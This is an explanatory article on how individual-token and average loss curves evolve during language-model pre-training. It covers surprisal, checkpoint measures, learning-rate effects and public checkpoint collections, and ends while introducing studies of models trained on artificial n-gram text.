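# Learning curves in language-model pre-training: what models acquire, and in what order

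## What is a learning curve in pre-training?

A learning curve in pre-training shows how well a language model predicts text at successive points in its training. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Pre-training is the first stage of building one, in which the model works through an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, predicting each next piece and then adjusting itself to predict a little better. Researchers plot the quality of those predictions against the amount of training, both for whole collections of text and for one word in one sentence, to try to work out what models acquire and in what order. The two kinds of plot look very different, and much of the research on learning curves starts from that difference.

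### Tokens, training steps and checkpoints

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens can spell out almost anything. One test passage in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), by Chang, Tu and Bergen, contains the product name "fastlane", which splits into "fast" and "lane", so the model has to predict "lane" from "fast" and everything before it. That occurrence of "lane", together with the text before it, is a token in context. Each token in context has its own learning curve, so "lane" in another sentence has a separate curve.

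Models of this kind are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token only from the tokens before it. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), contrasts them with masked models such as BERT, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides. Most autoregressive models today are transformers, networks of stacked layers whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, an attention head scores the tokens so far for relevance and brings information from the high-scoring ones to the current position. One head might draw mostly on the previous token, and another on an earlier mention of the same name.

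Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the model receives a batch of text and, at every position, produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the true text up to that point. The training program uses the probability of the token that actually came next to calculate a penalty, called the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over the batch. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, each step covered 256 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens, and training lasted a million steps.

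The training program periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each model in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, has 142 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, according to *Basic facts about language models during training*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture. Anyone can later load a checkpoint, give it a text and record the probabilities it assigns. For a learning curve, that text is normally held out, meaning it wasn't used in training. Models tend to assign inflated probabilities to passages they were trained on, so a curve based on those passages would partly measure memorization instead of the ability to predict new text.

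A run is one complete training of a model. It starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and goes through the training text in a shuffled order. Chang and colleagues did five runs with different seeds and orders, which lets them separate the features of a curve that recur from those that come from chance.

### Surprisal, average loss and perplexity

The usual score for one token in context is its surprisal. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, then

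surprisal = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A certain prediction that comes true costs 0 bits, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and every further halving adds another. An untrained model does little better than spread its probability evenly. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each one then gets 1/50,000, and the surprisal is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that" as the next token. The surprisal is 1.2 bits if the next token is "all" and 3.6 bits if it is "that". Surprisal depends only on the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. It is the same quantity as the training loss on that token, except that training software usually takes the natural logarithm, which gives the loss in nats. One nat equals 1.44 bits.

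The average loss L is the mean surprisal over all N tokens of a held-out text:

L = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the surprisal of token number i. Textbooks call it cross-entropy. Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

perplexity = 2^L

with L in bits. A model that divides its probability evenly among k options has a perplexity of k, so the untrained model above has a perplexity of 50,000. Some publications quote log-perplexity, which is simply the average loss again.

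### N-gram models and the entropy floor

These numbers are easier to interpret when compared with those of much simpler predictors. An n-gram model predicts the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens, using counts from its training text. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in that text. A bigram model (n = 2) uses only the preceding token.

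Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, count words in a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the 14 words are "am", so a unigram model gives "am" a probability of 2/14 everywhere, for a loss of 2.8 bits. But "I" occurs three times, and "am" follows it twice. A bigram model, which uses one word of context, therefore gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". Its loss on "am" there is 0.6 bits, 2.2 bits lower than the unigram model's.

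Each added word of context improves prediction less than the one before. Jurafsky and Martin trained unigram, bigram and trigram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 (9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word) on other text from the newspaper. Longer n-grams also have too few examples to learn from. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words, but their vocabulary allows 844 million different word pairs, nearly all of which never occur. A neural network can get round this by treating similar contexts alike. Researchers studying learning curves mostly use n-gram models as reference points. If an early checkpoint's predictions closely match those of a bigram model, there is little reason to think it has learned more than word pairs.

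No predictor can bring the average loss on ordinary text down to zero, because the earlier words do not settle what comes next. Take a large set of passages that end in "the coin came up", half of which continue with "heads" and half with "tails". The best possible predictor gives each a probability of one half and pays 1 bit every time. A model that put 0.9 on "heads" would pay only 0.15 bits when it was right but 3.3 bits when it was wrong, an average of 1.7. No other split gets below 1 bit on average. In general the limit is the entropy

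H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the true probability of each continuation w. This is the entropy floor, the surprisal that remains even for a perfect predictor. A curve that levels off at 1 bit may thus belong to a token about which the model has nothing left to learn.

We don't know the true probabilities for real text, so we can't calculate the entropy floor exactly; a good model's average loss only gives an upper limit for it. Formulas for the falling loss usually include a constant to account for the floor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the loss as k·a^(−α) + E, where a is the amount of training and k, α and E are numbers fitted to the data. As a grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E. When a is measured in training steps, E includes both the entropy floor and the extra loss that a model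 of that size would still have however long it trained.

### What the average leaves out

A model's average loss can fall while its loss on some words rises. An example, again from Jurafsky and Martin, uses a toy language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". One model assigns each colour a probability of one third, so its loss is 1.6 bits on every word. Another assigns 0.8 to "red" and 0.1 to each of the other two colours. Its average loss is lower, at 0.9 bits, but its loss on "blue" is 3.3 bits, more than double the first model's.

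The same can happen during a run. The table gives the surprisal, in bits, of three invented tokens at five checkpoints, the first taken partway through training.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Token B | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Token C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The mean falls by exactly one bit from each checkpoint to the next. Token A makes all its progress by the third checkpoint. Token B stays at 11 bits, a probability of about 1 in 2,000, while A is improving, and starts to drop only when A has finished. Token C gets worse throughout, from a probability of 1/8 to 1/128. Three tokens that each went from 8 bits to 4 in even steps would produce the same bottom row, so no one could tell the two cases apart from that row alone.

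The curves of real tokens often look more like A, B and C than like their mean. Chang and colleagues tracked a million held-out tokens in context and found sudden falls and rises in individual curves, while the loss on the whole corpus fell smoothly. The training text was in random order throughout, so a change of material cannot explain the jumps. Wang and colleagues, who used larger models, describe a typical token's loss as staying on a high plateau, dropping over a short interval and then staying on a lower plateau.

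The mean in the table falls evenly only because the numbers were chosen carefully. Nobody chooses the numbers in a real run, yet the average is still smooth enough for developers to extrapolate it when they decide how large a model to train and on how much text. The central puzzle about these curves is how such uneven parts produce a smooth average.

### What people conclude from the curves

Researchers use learning curves to argue about what a model has learned, when it learned it, and by which mechanism. The evidence is strongest for what the model learned, weaker for when, and weakest for the mechanism.

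The choice of test text largely determines what a learning curve can show about what a model has acquired. Suppose the surprisal of "are" in "the keys are" falls during training. The model may have learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, or only that "are" often follows "keys", which a bigram model could also learn. "The keys to the cabinet are" is a better test because the word just before the verb is singular, so word pairs favour "is". A falling curve shows that a prediction has improved, but narrowing down the reason takes a comparison like this one.

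*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that average loss on held-out text shows how much a model gains from extra computation, but not which skills it gains or in what order. The study therefore tracks accuracy on separate tasks across checkpoints. Any claim about timing also needs a rule for when a token or skill counts as learned, because learning curves are noisy and change gradually. Different rules can give different times.

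Mechanisms are even harder to infer, because surprisal measures only the network's output. Checkpoints, however, let researchers examine the network's internals. Conjecture found that the distribution of certain attention weights in Pythia models changed shape fairly suddenly, at around step 20,000 of 140,000. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention heads that copy from previous text appear at a bend in the training curve. When two changes coincide, there is good reason to look for a connection, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

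All of these arguments rest on curves from a single run, which follow one network from checkpoint to checkpoint. Other plots of loss compare finished models, and people easily confuse the two. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish between the number of training steps, the amount of data and the size of the model. Only a curve plotted against training steps follows the same network as it learns.

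A prominent recent plot compares finished models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models. The scores all come from one fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The plot cannot show what any model learned first, because each point is a separate model plotted by release date.

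Scores are also hard to compare between developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this difficulty against the proposal, since models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, get different scores. If one tokenizer cuts a page into 500 tokens and another into 400, an equally good prediction of the whole page gives a higher average surprisal per token under the second. Within a single run, the tokenizer and network size stay fixed, so if the test text does too, a change in a token's surprisal reflects a change in the weights.

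## How are the curves of single tokens recorded and measured?

The raw record of a single token's curve is a list of surprisals, one from each checkpoint of a run. Before researchers can say that a model learned the token at, for example, step 3,000, they must also decide how far apart to save the checkpoints, how to smooth the curve and what counts as learned. These decisions can change the step by a factor of more than 100. Chang and colleagues describe theirs in detail, so their study is a good example to follow in full.

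### Recording a million curves

Their text came from the English part of OSCAR, a public corpus of web pages. They cut it into sequences of 128 tokens, kept 80% of them (5.1 billion tokens) for training and set the rest aside. All five models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and have 12 layers and 124 million weights. A run of a million steps, at 256 sequences per step, gets through far more than 5.1 billion tokens:

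1,000,000 × 256 × 128 ≈ 32.8 billion tokens

32.8 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 6.4

Each run therefore passed over its training text about 6.4 times. That much repetition makes memorization more likely, and held-out test text more important.

The researchers sampled ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out sequences, for a total of one million tokens in context. They measured each token's surprisal at all 222 checkpoints of every run, which gives 222 million surprisals per run and 1.1 billion in all. Training the models and scoring the tokens took about 2,220 hours on an RTX A6000 graphics card.

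Models change fastest at the start. Evenly spaced checkpoints would either miss the early changes or fill the disks with near-identical copies later on. Chang and colleagues let the gap widen steadily, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. Checkpoint number n then falls at

step(n) ≈ 4,016 · (e^(0.0249n) − 1)

The first three of the 222 checkpoints are at steps 0, 101 and 205, and the last is at step 981,536. About 50 fall within the first 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run, and only 11 fall within the last quarter.

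### Five measures for one curve

A token's raw surprisal fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, so for some purposes the researchers first smooth it with a generalized additive model (GAM), a standard statistical tool for fitting flexible curves to data. Here the fitted curve is made of 25 straight segments, joined end to end, that track surprisal against the logarithm of the step count. If the segments are equally wide on that logarithmic axis, each covers a stretch in which the step count grows by about 45%, and the smoothing blurs any change much shorter than that.

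The table shows an invented smoothed curve.

| Step | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed surprisal (bits) | 15.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Age of acquisition is the base-10 logarithm of the step at which the smoothed curve first gets halfway from chance to its minimum. Chance is 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 and the minimum here is 3.6 bits, so the threshold is (15.6 + 3.6) / 2 = 9.6 bits. The curve crosses this threshold midway between steps 1,000 and 10,000 on the logarithmic axis, so the age of acquisition is 3.5, or roughly step 3,200.

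Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the smoothed curve. This curve rises by 1.5 bits between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and by 0.8 bits after step 300,000, for a total of 2.3 bits. The first rise counts in full even though the curve later fell below the level where that rise began.

Final surprisal is the mean surprisal over the last quarter of training, which includes only 11 checkpoints. Variability across steps is the standard deviation over the same checkpoints. If their surprisals average 4.3 bits and typically differ from that average by 0.2 bits, final surprisal is 4.3 bits and variability is 0.2 bits.

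Variability across runs measures how much the smoothed curves for the same token differ from one run to another. The researchers take the squared distance between the curves for each pair of runs, then average over the ten possible pairs. Suppose another run's curve matched the one in the table except at steps 10,000 and 1,000,000, where it was 1 bit higher. The squared distance over the table's six steps would be 1² + 1² = 2.

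All five measures correlate positively with one another over the million tokens. Tokens with a high final surprisal also tend to have high forgettability (r = 0.62), more variability across steps (0.46) and across runs (0.45), and a later age of acquisition (0.31). Part of this follows from the definitions, since a late rise in surprisal raises both forgettability and final surprisal. Age of acquisition and forgettability are almost unrelated (0.14), so when a model learns a token hardly predicts whether it will later get worse at it. The scores also largely agree from run to run, most closely for final surprisal (0.98) and least for variability across steps (0.65).

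Forgettability and final surprisal are both needed because, in exceptional cases, one is very high while the other is very low. Chang and colleagues found 269 tokens with very high forgettability and very low final surprisal. In 92% of them, the smoothed curve rose by more than 2.5 bits and later came back down. Another 32 tokens had very low forgettability and very high final surprisal. Most of their curves had barely moved from where they started, so the model had learned little that it could forget.

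The halfway rule also works poorly for tokens of that kind, because its threshold depends on the curve's own minimum, however high that is. Suppose a token starts at 15.6 bits, dips to 15.0 at step 500 and then climbs back. Its threshold is 15.3 bits, so it gets an early age of acquisition, although the model never gave it a probability above about 1 in 33,000. This also happens with real tokens. Chang and colleagues picked out 122 that were in the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition, and 96% of them never improved on chance by more than 5%. Unless the analyst first sets a minimum improvement, a list of the earliest-learned tokens will include some that the model never learned.

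### Fitting one drop with a sigmoid

Wang and colleagues dated tokens in a different way. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from one level to another:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the training step, ℓ_post is the loss on the plateau after the drop, and the drop size Δ is how far the loss falls from the plateau before it. The learning time τ is the step at which the function σ equals one half and the loss is midway between the plateaus. The sharpness λ sets how quickly the loss falls. The loss goes from 10% to 90% of the way down in about 4.4/λ steps, which is about 4,400 steps for a sharpness of 0.001 per step.

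The fit can also describe a token whose prediction gets worse, because Δ may be negative. Wang and colleagues class a token as learned, early-learning, late-learning or unlearned, depending on where its learning time falls. They use the learning times of all the tokens to explain the shape of the average loss.

They claim only that the sigmoid is a simple way to pick out the main drop from a noisy record, not that tokens really follow a logistic curve. Even that claim is open to question. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* tracked token losses in OLMo-2 models and found that the curves varied, were often noisy and had no obvious shared form, though power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. A power law flattens out gradually and has no plateau before the drop, so it has no natural centre. A sigmoid fitted to such a curve would still give a learning time,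 but that time would depend heavily on the length of training.

### When the two methods disagree

The two methods give the same learning time if a token's surprisal falls from chance to its minimum in a single drop. Many tokens follow a less direct curve. Suppose a token's surprisal drops from 15.6 bits at step 100 to 8.6 bits at step 1,000, as the model learns how common the word is. It stays there until step 150,000, then falls to 3.6 bits by step 250,000 as the model learns to use the context. The halfway threshold is again 9.6 bits, which the curve passes at about step 720. A sigmoid fitted to evenly spaced steps would give a learning time of about step 200,000. It would fit the later drop because the earlier one ends within the first thousandth of a million-step run.

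Both dates are valid. Age of acquisition is when the model first got most of the way from knowing nothing, and learning time is when the largest lasting change occurred on the chosen axis. But the halfway rule can be sensitive to the height of the middle plateau. If the plateau were at 10.6 bits instead of 8.6, the curve would not cross 9.6 until the later drop, and the age of acquisition would move from step 720 to about step 164,000.

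The real drop sizes suggest that the methods often measure different parts of a curve. The median drop in Wang and colleagues' fits is 0.815. If that is in nats, as training losses usually are, it equals 1.2 bits, which means the token's probability slightly more than doubles. For any token that a model predicts well, the loss falls many bits from its chance level. Most of this fall probably happens too early to show much on a linear time axis, so the sigmoid would describe a later and smaller improvement.

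The two measures also give different results for a token that improves, gets worse and improves again. Age of acquisition counts only the first crossing, while the sigmoid must represent the whole history as one change, which could be any of the three.

### The time axis, the checkpoints and the noise

Whether learning looks sudden depends partly on whether time is plotted on a logarithmic or a linear axis. A drop that lasts from step 1,000 to step 2,000 is as wide as one from step 100,000 to step 200,000 on a logarithmic axis, but a hundred times narrower on a linear one. The choice of scale also changes averages. If one run learns a token at step 1,000 and another at step 100,000, the average date is step 10,000 on the logarithmic scale and step 50,500 on the linear one.

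The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely any method can date a change. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looked for turning points in grammatical ability using checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. A shift that first appears at step 1,250 could have happened at any time after step 350. The gaps can be much larger in studies of big models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* sampled about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run, which leaves tens of billions of tokens between neighbouring checkpoints, comparable to the 33 billion in an entire run by Chang and colleagues.

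Researchers also use only some of the public checkpoints to save computing time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 from each Pythia run, 20 of them from before step 10,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000th step. That selection works well for detecting changes in the first few hundred steps, but a change at step 4,000 and another at step 12,000 would look simultaneous.

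Noise is a problem even when the checkpoints are close together. The weights keep shifting, so a score can be unusually good or bad at the moment of saving. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example from a test of whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. At step 10,000, a model that had first trained on artificial data scored 2.93 points better than one that hadn't, but averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards, it scored 0.28 points worse.

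The usual remedy is to average or smooth over checkpoints. Extra runs help further but take a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests that variation between the checkpoints of one run can indicate how much results would vary across runs. The study trained ten models with a billion weights each, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data, and scored them on a range of benchmarks. Benchmarks whose scores varied more over the last few checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more with the starting weights (R² = 0.82) and the data order (R² = 0.86). The relationship is weaker for single tokens. In Chang and colleagues' data, variability across steps and variability across runs correlate at 0.57.

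### How the learning rate moves the curve

The learning rate is the number that scales every change to the weights. Developers usually raise it from zero over the early steps (warmup) and later lower it (decay). The common cosine schedule starts lowering it right after warmup, along a cosine curve. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Both schedules change the loss curve even when the training text stays the same.

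Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, worked out a formula for the effect on the average loss:

L(t) = L₀ + A · S(t)^(−α) − D(t)

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates up to step t, including warmup, and L₀, A and α are fitted constants. S(t) replaces the step count because a step at half the learning rate moves the weights roughly half as far. D(t) is the extra reduction in loss from learning-rate decay, and is approximately proportional to how far the learning rate has dropped below its peak. After fitting the constants to at most three runs, Luo and colleagues could accurately predict the loss curves of runs with schedules not used in the fit.

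*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss starts to improve much faster as soon as decay begins. It cites an explanation that compares training to travelling down a river valley. At a high learning rate, the model moves along the valley but keeps bouncing up its sides. Lowering the rate lets the model settle to the bottom, and the loss then reflects progress it had already made along the valley. If this is right, a token's surprisal may fall during decay because of something the model learned much earlier.

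A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run. Luo and colleagues point out that the learning rate hasn't come down as far as it would have in a complete schedule of that length, so the loss is different. A checkpoint taken 100 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run therefore doesn't show what a model would know after a complete 100-billion-token run.

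Warmup matters most when curves are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Chang and colleagues raised the learning rate over 10,000 steps and then lowered it linearly. Those 10,000 steps are 1% of the run but take up half of an axis that goes from step 100 to step 1,000,000. At step 1,000 the learning rate is a tenth of its peak. While it is rising, the sum S(t) grows with the square of the step count, so it increases a hundredfold between steps 1,000 and 10,000. If the formula also holds during warmup, early drops will look steeper on this axis than they would at a constant learning rate. The schedule can also have lasting effects. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared several warmup lengths and found that their ranking by loss mostly stayed the same through the decay phase.

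With a straight-line decay to zero, the learning rate has fallen to a quarter of its peak when the last quarter of training begins, and it keeps shrinking. Chang and colleagues' variability across steps therefore measures how much a token's surprisal changes while the weights are changing less and less. Wang and colleagues used no decay in their run over training steps, so decay cannot have caused any of its late drops, but their warmup took up the first 10% of training.

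Comparing tokens within one run avoids some of this, because they all share the same schedule. Repeating the run with another seed doesn't help, since the schedule normally stays the same. If a token's curve bends at step 10,000 in five runs with different seeds, the bend could still come from the end of warmup. Training the same model under a different schedule would test this directly.

### Public collections of checkpoints

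Most researchers can't afford to train their own models for this purpose, and they rely on a handful of public collections.

| Collection | Models | Main use for learning curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten sizes, 14 million to 12 billion weights | Comparing sizes on the same data |
| PolyPythias | Nine extra runs for each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million | Separating regular features from chance |
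| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | Comparing sizes in newer, larger models |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Relating curves to the exact training data |
| LLM360 | Amber and Crystal, both 7 billion | Comparing mixtures of training data |
| Parc | Three architectures, 130 to 169 million, six runs each | Comparing kinds of network |

Pythia has the best coverage of early training. Its 154 checkpoints per run include the evenly spaced ones that Conjecture's researchers used, plus step 0 and every power of two up to step 512. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added the extra runs, bringing the total to ten for each of the five smaller sizes. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the training program packs documents into sequences, so the runs show the overall effect of chance but don't separate these two causes. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest of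 the five sizes, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Someone who studied only one of those two runs could have mistaken its oddities for general facts about learning.

OLMo is a series of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of every intermediate checkpoint and the training data. The main stage of training covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage of 100 billion tokens concentrates on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a third teaches the model to handle long documents. A sudden improvement in a curve where two stages meet may reflect the new material. The learning rate also matters when reading these curves. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) sampled the 267 published checkpoints of an Ai2 model and found that its internal organization of meanings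 varied a good deal while the learning rate was high and settled as the rate fell to zero.

The OLMo collections are less suited to studying the very beginning of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, and the first checkpoint it used after the untrained model is from step 1,000, when the model had read about 4 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues' models had read 33 million tokens by step 1,000.

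Unlike the others, LLM360 allows a comparison between two models of the same size trained on different data. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary prose, and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. If an ability appears at different times in the two models, the difference in data is an obvious possible cause.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, built Parc to test whether learning curves depend on the kind of network. It contains transformers and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. All three kinds use the same tokenizer, and runs with the same seed read the same text at each step. Each of the 18 runs has 73 checkpoints, for a total of 1,314. The runs last only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens,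 so they can't show anything that develops later in training.

Comparing curves between collections takes extra care because the tokenizers differ, so Michaelov and colleagues tested only words that form a single token in every model's vocabulary. They also had to work around faults in the public files. They ran the Pythia models at a higher numerical precision than in the original training because the lower precision had a known problem. In a collection of GPT-2 models in two sizes, one of the larger models had a known fault, so they excluded the runs with that seed at both sizes. In another GPT-2 run, the checkpoint at step 256,000 differed sharply from the rest. A damaged file like that could easily be mistaken for brief forgetting on a learning curve.

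## What do models learn to predict first?

Language models first learn how common each token is, so their early predictions resemble those of a unigram model. They then learn which tokens tend to follow which, and their predictions resemble those of a bigram model. Later they learn to use longer stretches of text, as models with longer contexts do. Researchers have found this order in three kinds of network and in models from 14 million to 12 billion weights. They are less certain about what happens inside the network during these phases.

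### Text generated during training

The change is visible in the text a model generates at different checkpoints. Chang and colleagues gave their models the prompt "This is" and recorded the continuations.

| Step | Tokens read | Output (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | This is469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta |
| 100 | 3.3 million | This is,, |
| 1,000 | 33 million | This is a few of the first of the same of |
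| 10,000 | 330 million | This is a great way to make a difference in your life. |
| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | This is a great opportunity to own a beautiful home |

They also had the models continue 100 held-out passages. At step 100, 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", commas or periods. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained "of the first", and 71.1% contained it at least twice. Most sentences were coherent by step 10,000, but 10.8% of the continuations still repeated a three-word phrase at least three times. That share fell to 4.7% by the end of training.

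These samples exaggerate how repetitive the models' predictions were. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.3, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and then rescales them to sum to 1. A token twice as probable as another becomes about ten times as likely to be sampled. The models at step 100 therefore assigned "the", commas and periods a combined probability much less than 99.8%.

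### Comparing checkpoints with n-gram models

Chang and colleagues made a more exact comparison by correlating the network's surprisals at each checkpoint with those of n-gram models on the same tokens. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000. The correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

The phrase "of the first", which already depends on word pairs, appears at about the same time as the unigram peak. One likely explanation is that the models had learned what follows a few very common tokens, such as "of", while their predictions after most other tokens still depended on token frequency alone.

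Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the order holds for other networks. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints from the training runs of Pythia models (including the extra seeds), GPT-2 models of two sizes, and their own Parc models, which include transformers, Mamba networks and RWKV networks. The main test set had 77,999 words, each taken from the fifth position or later in a different web sentence. None of the sentences appeared in any model's training data.

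For each word, they estimated five n-gram probabilities, from unigram to 5-gram, using counts from the data on which the model was trained. Many five-word sequences never occur even in a huge corpus, so they used a simple rule known as stupid backoff:

p(word | last 4 words) = count(all 5 words) / count(last 4 words), if the 5 words occur together

p(word | last 4 words) = 0.4 · p(word | last 3 words), otherwise

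Suppose a five-word sequence never occurs, but its last four words occur together 3 times, and the first three of those four occur together 60 times. The estimate is then 0.4 × 3/60 = 0.02, or 5.6 bits. If the four-word sequence never occurs either, the rule drops another word and multiplies by 0.4 again. The results don't add up to 1, so they are scores rather than true probabilities, but this matters little for a correlation.

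In every group of models, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by the correlations with progressively longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, so the predictions were moving away from the simpler statistics. Small models ended up nearly as close to the 5-gram probabilities as large ones did, but they stayed closer to the unigram probabilities.

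The three architectures also made similar predictions. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from different Parc runs correlated at 0.93 or more, even between a transformer and a Mamba or RWKV network.

The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 models went through them later. The number of training tokens does not explain the timing either. Pythia models trained on about 2 million tokens per step, and the other models on about 0.5 million. If the number of tokens determined the timing, the other models should have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia, but they generally needed fewer.

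### Separating frequency, word sequences and meaning

These correlations overlap because common words tend to have high 5-gram probabilities. A model that had learned only word frequency would therefore still correlate with a 5-gram model. A word could also be easier to predict because its meaning fits the context. In "the fisherman repaired his", "net" fits the topic better than "tax", regardless of the exact word sequence.

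Michaelov and colleagues measured this fit with fastText, a tool that represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector) based on the words around it in a large corpus. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of the preceding words and calculated the cosine similarity between that average and the target word's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Giving later words more weight in the average, instead of weighting all the words equally, made little difference.

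The choice of vectors mattered more. Similarity scores based on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, correlated with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, compared with 0.34 or 0.35 for scores based on Wikipedia. The Common Crawl scores matched the models' predictions best at about the unigram peak, and the Wikipedia scores at about the trigram peak. Someone using only the Common Crawl scores could have concluded that models learn meaning as early as frequency, even though those scores largely measured frequency.

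In a second experiment, the researchers therefore fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

log p(model) ≈ a · log p(unigram) + b · log p(5-gram) + c · similarity + constant

They first put all the variables on a common scale. Each coefficient then shows how strongly one predictor is associated with the model's predictions when the other two are held constant. The coefficients changed in three phases:

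- In phase 1, the unigram coefficient rises steeply to its peak. The similarity coefficient also rises, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
- In phase 2, the unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
- In phase 3, all the changes slow down and the coefficients begin to level off.

Similarity kept a positive coefficient after the early steps, so the models' predictions reflect topic beyond what frequency and 5-grams capture. Most of the difference between the two sets of vectors disappeared. The results were similar across seeds and hardly changed when the researchers took the n-gram counts from a corpus the models had not trained on.

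The unigram coefficient also stayed above zero. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this as a lasting bias, in which models give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justify. But 5-gram counts give poor probability estimates for rare sequences, and a word's overall frequency helps to correct them, so even an unbiased predictor might have a positive unigram coefficient in this regression. The experiment shows that frequency adds information to the 5-gram score, but it doesn't directly demonstrate bias.

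The paper's abstract states that the three predictors explain "up to 98% of the variance" in language model behaviour. This figure is R², the share of the variation in log-probability between words that the regression reproduces. R² reached 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model, at the unigram peak, a brief period early in training when the models were predicting little more than how common each word is. It then fell sharply, though it stayed above 0.5 even in the largest models, so the 98% figure does not apply to finished models.

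### Testing models on artificial text

An earlier study, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024), measured Pythia's loss on artificial text generated from n-gram models, rather than comparing predictions on real text. In unigram text, each token is drawn at random according to its frequency. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it, so neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense.

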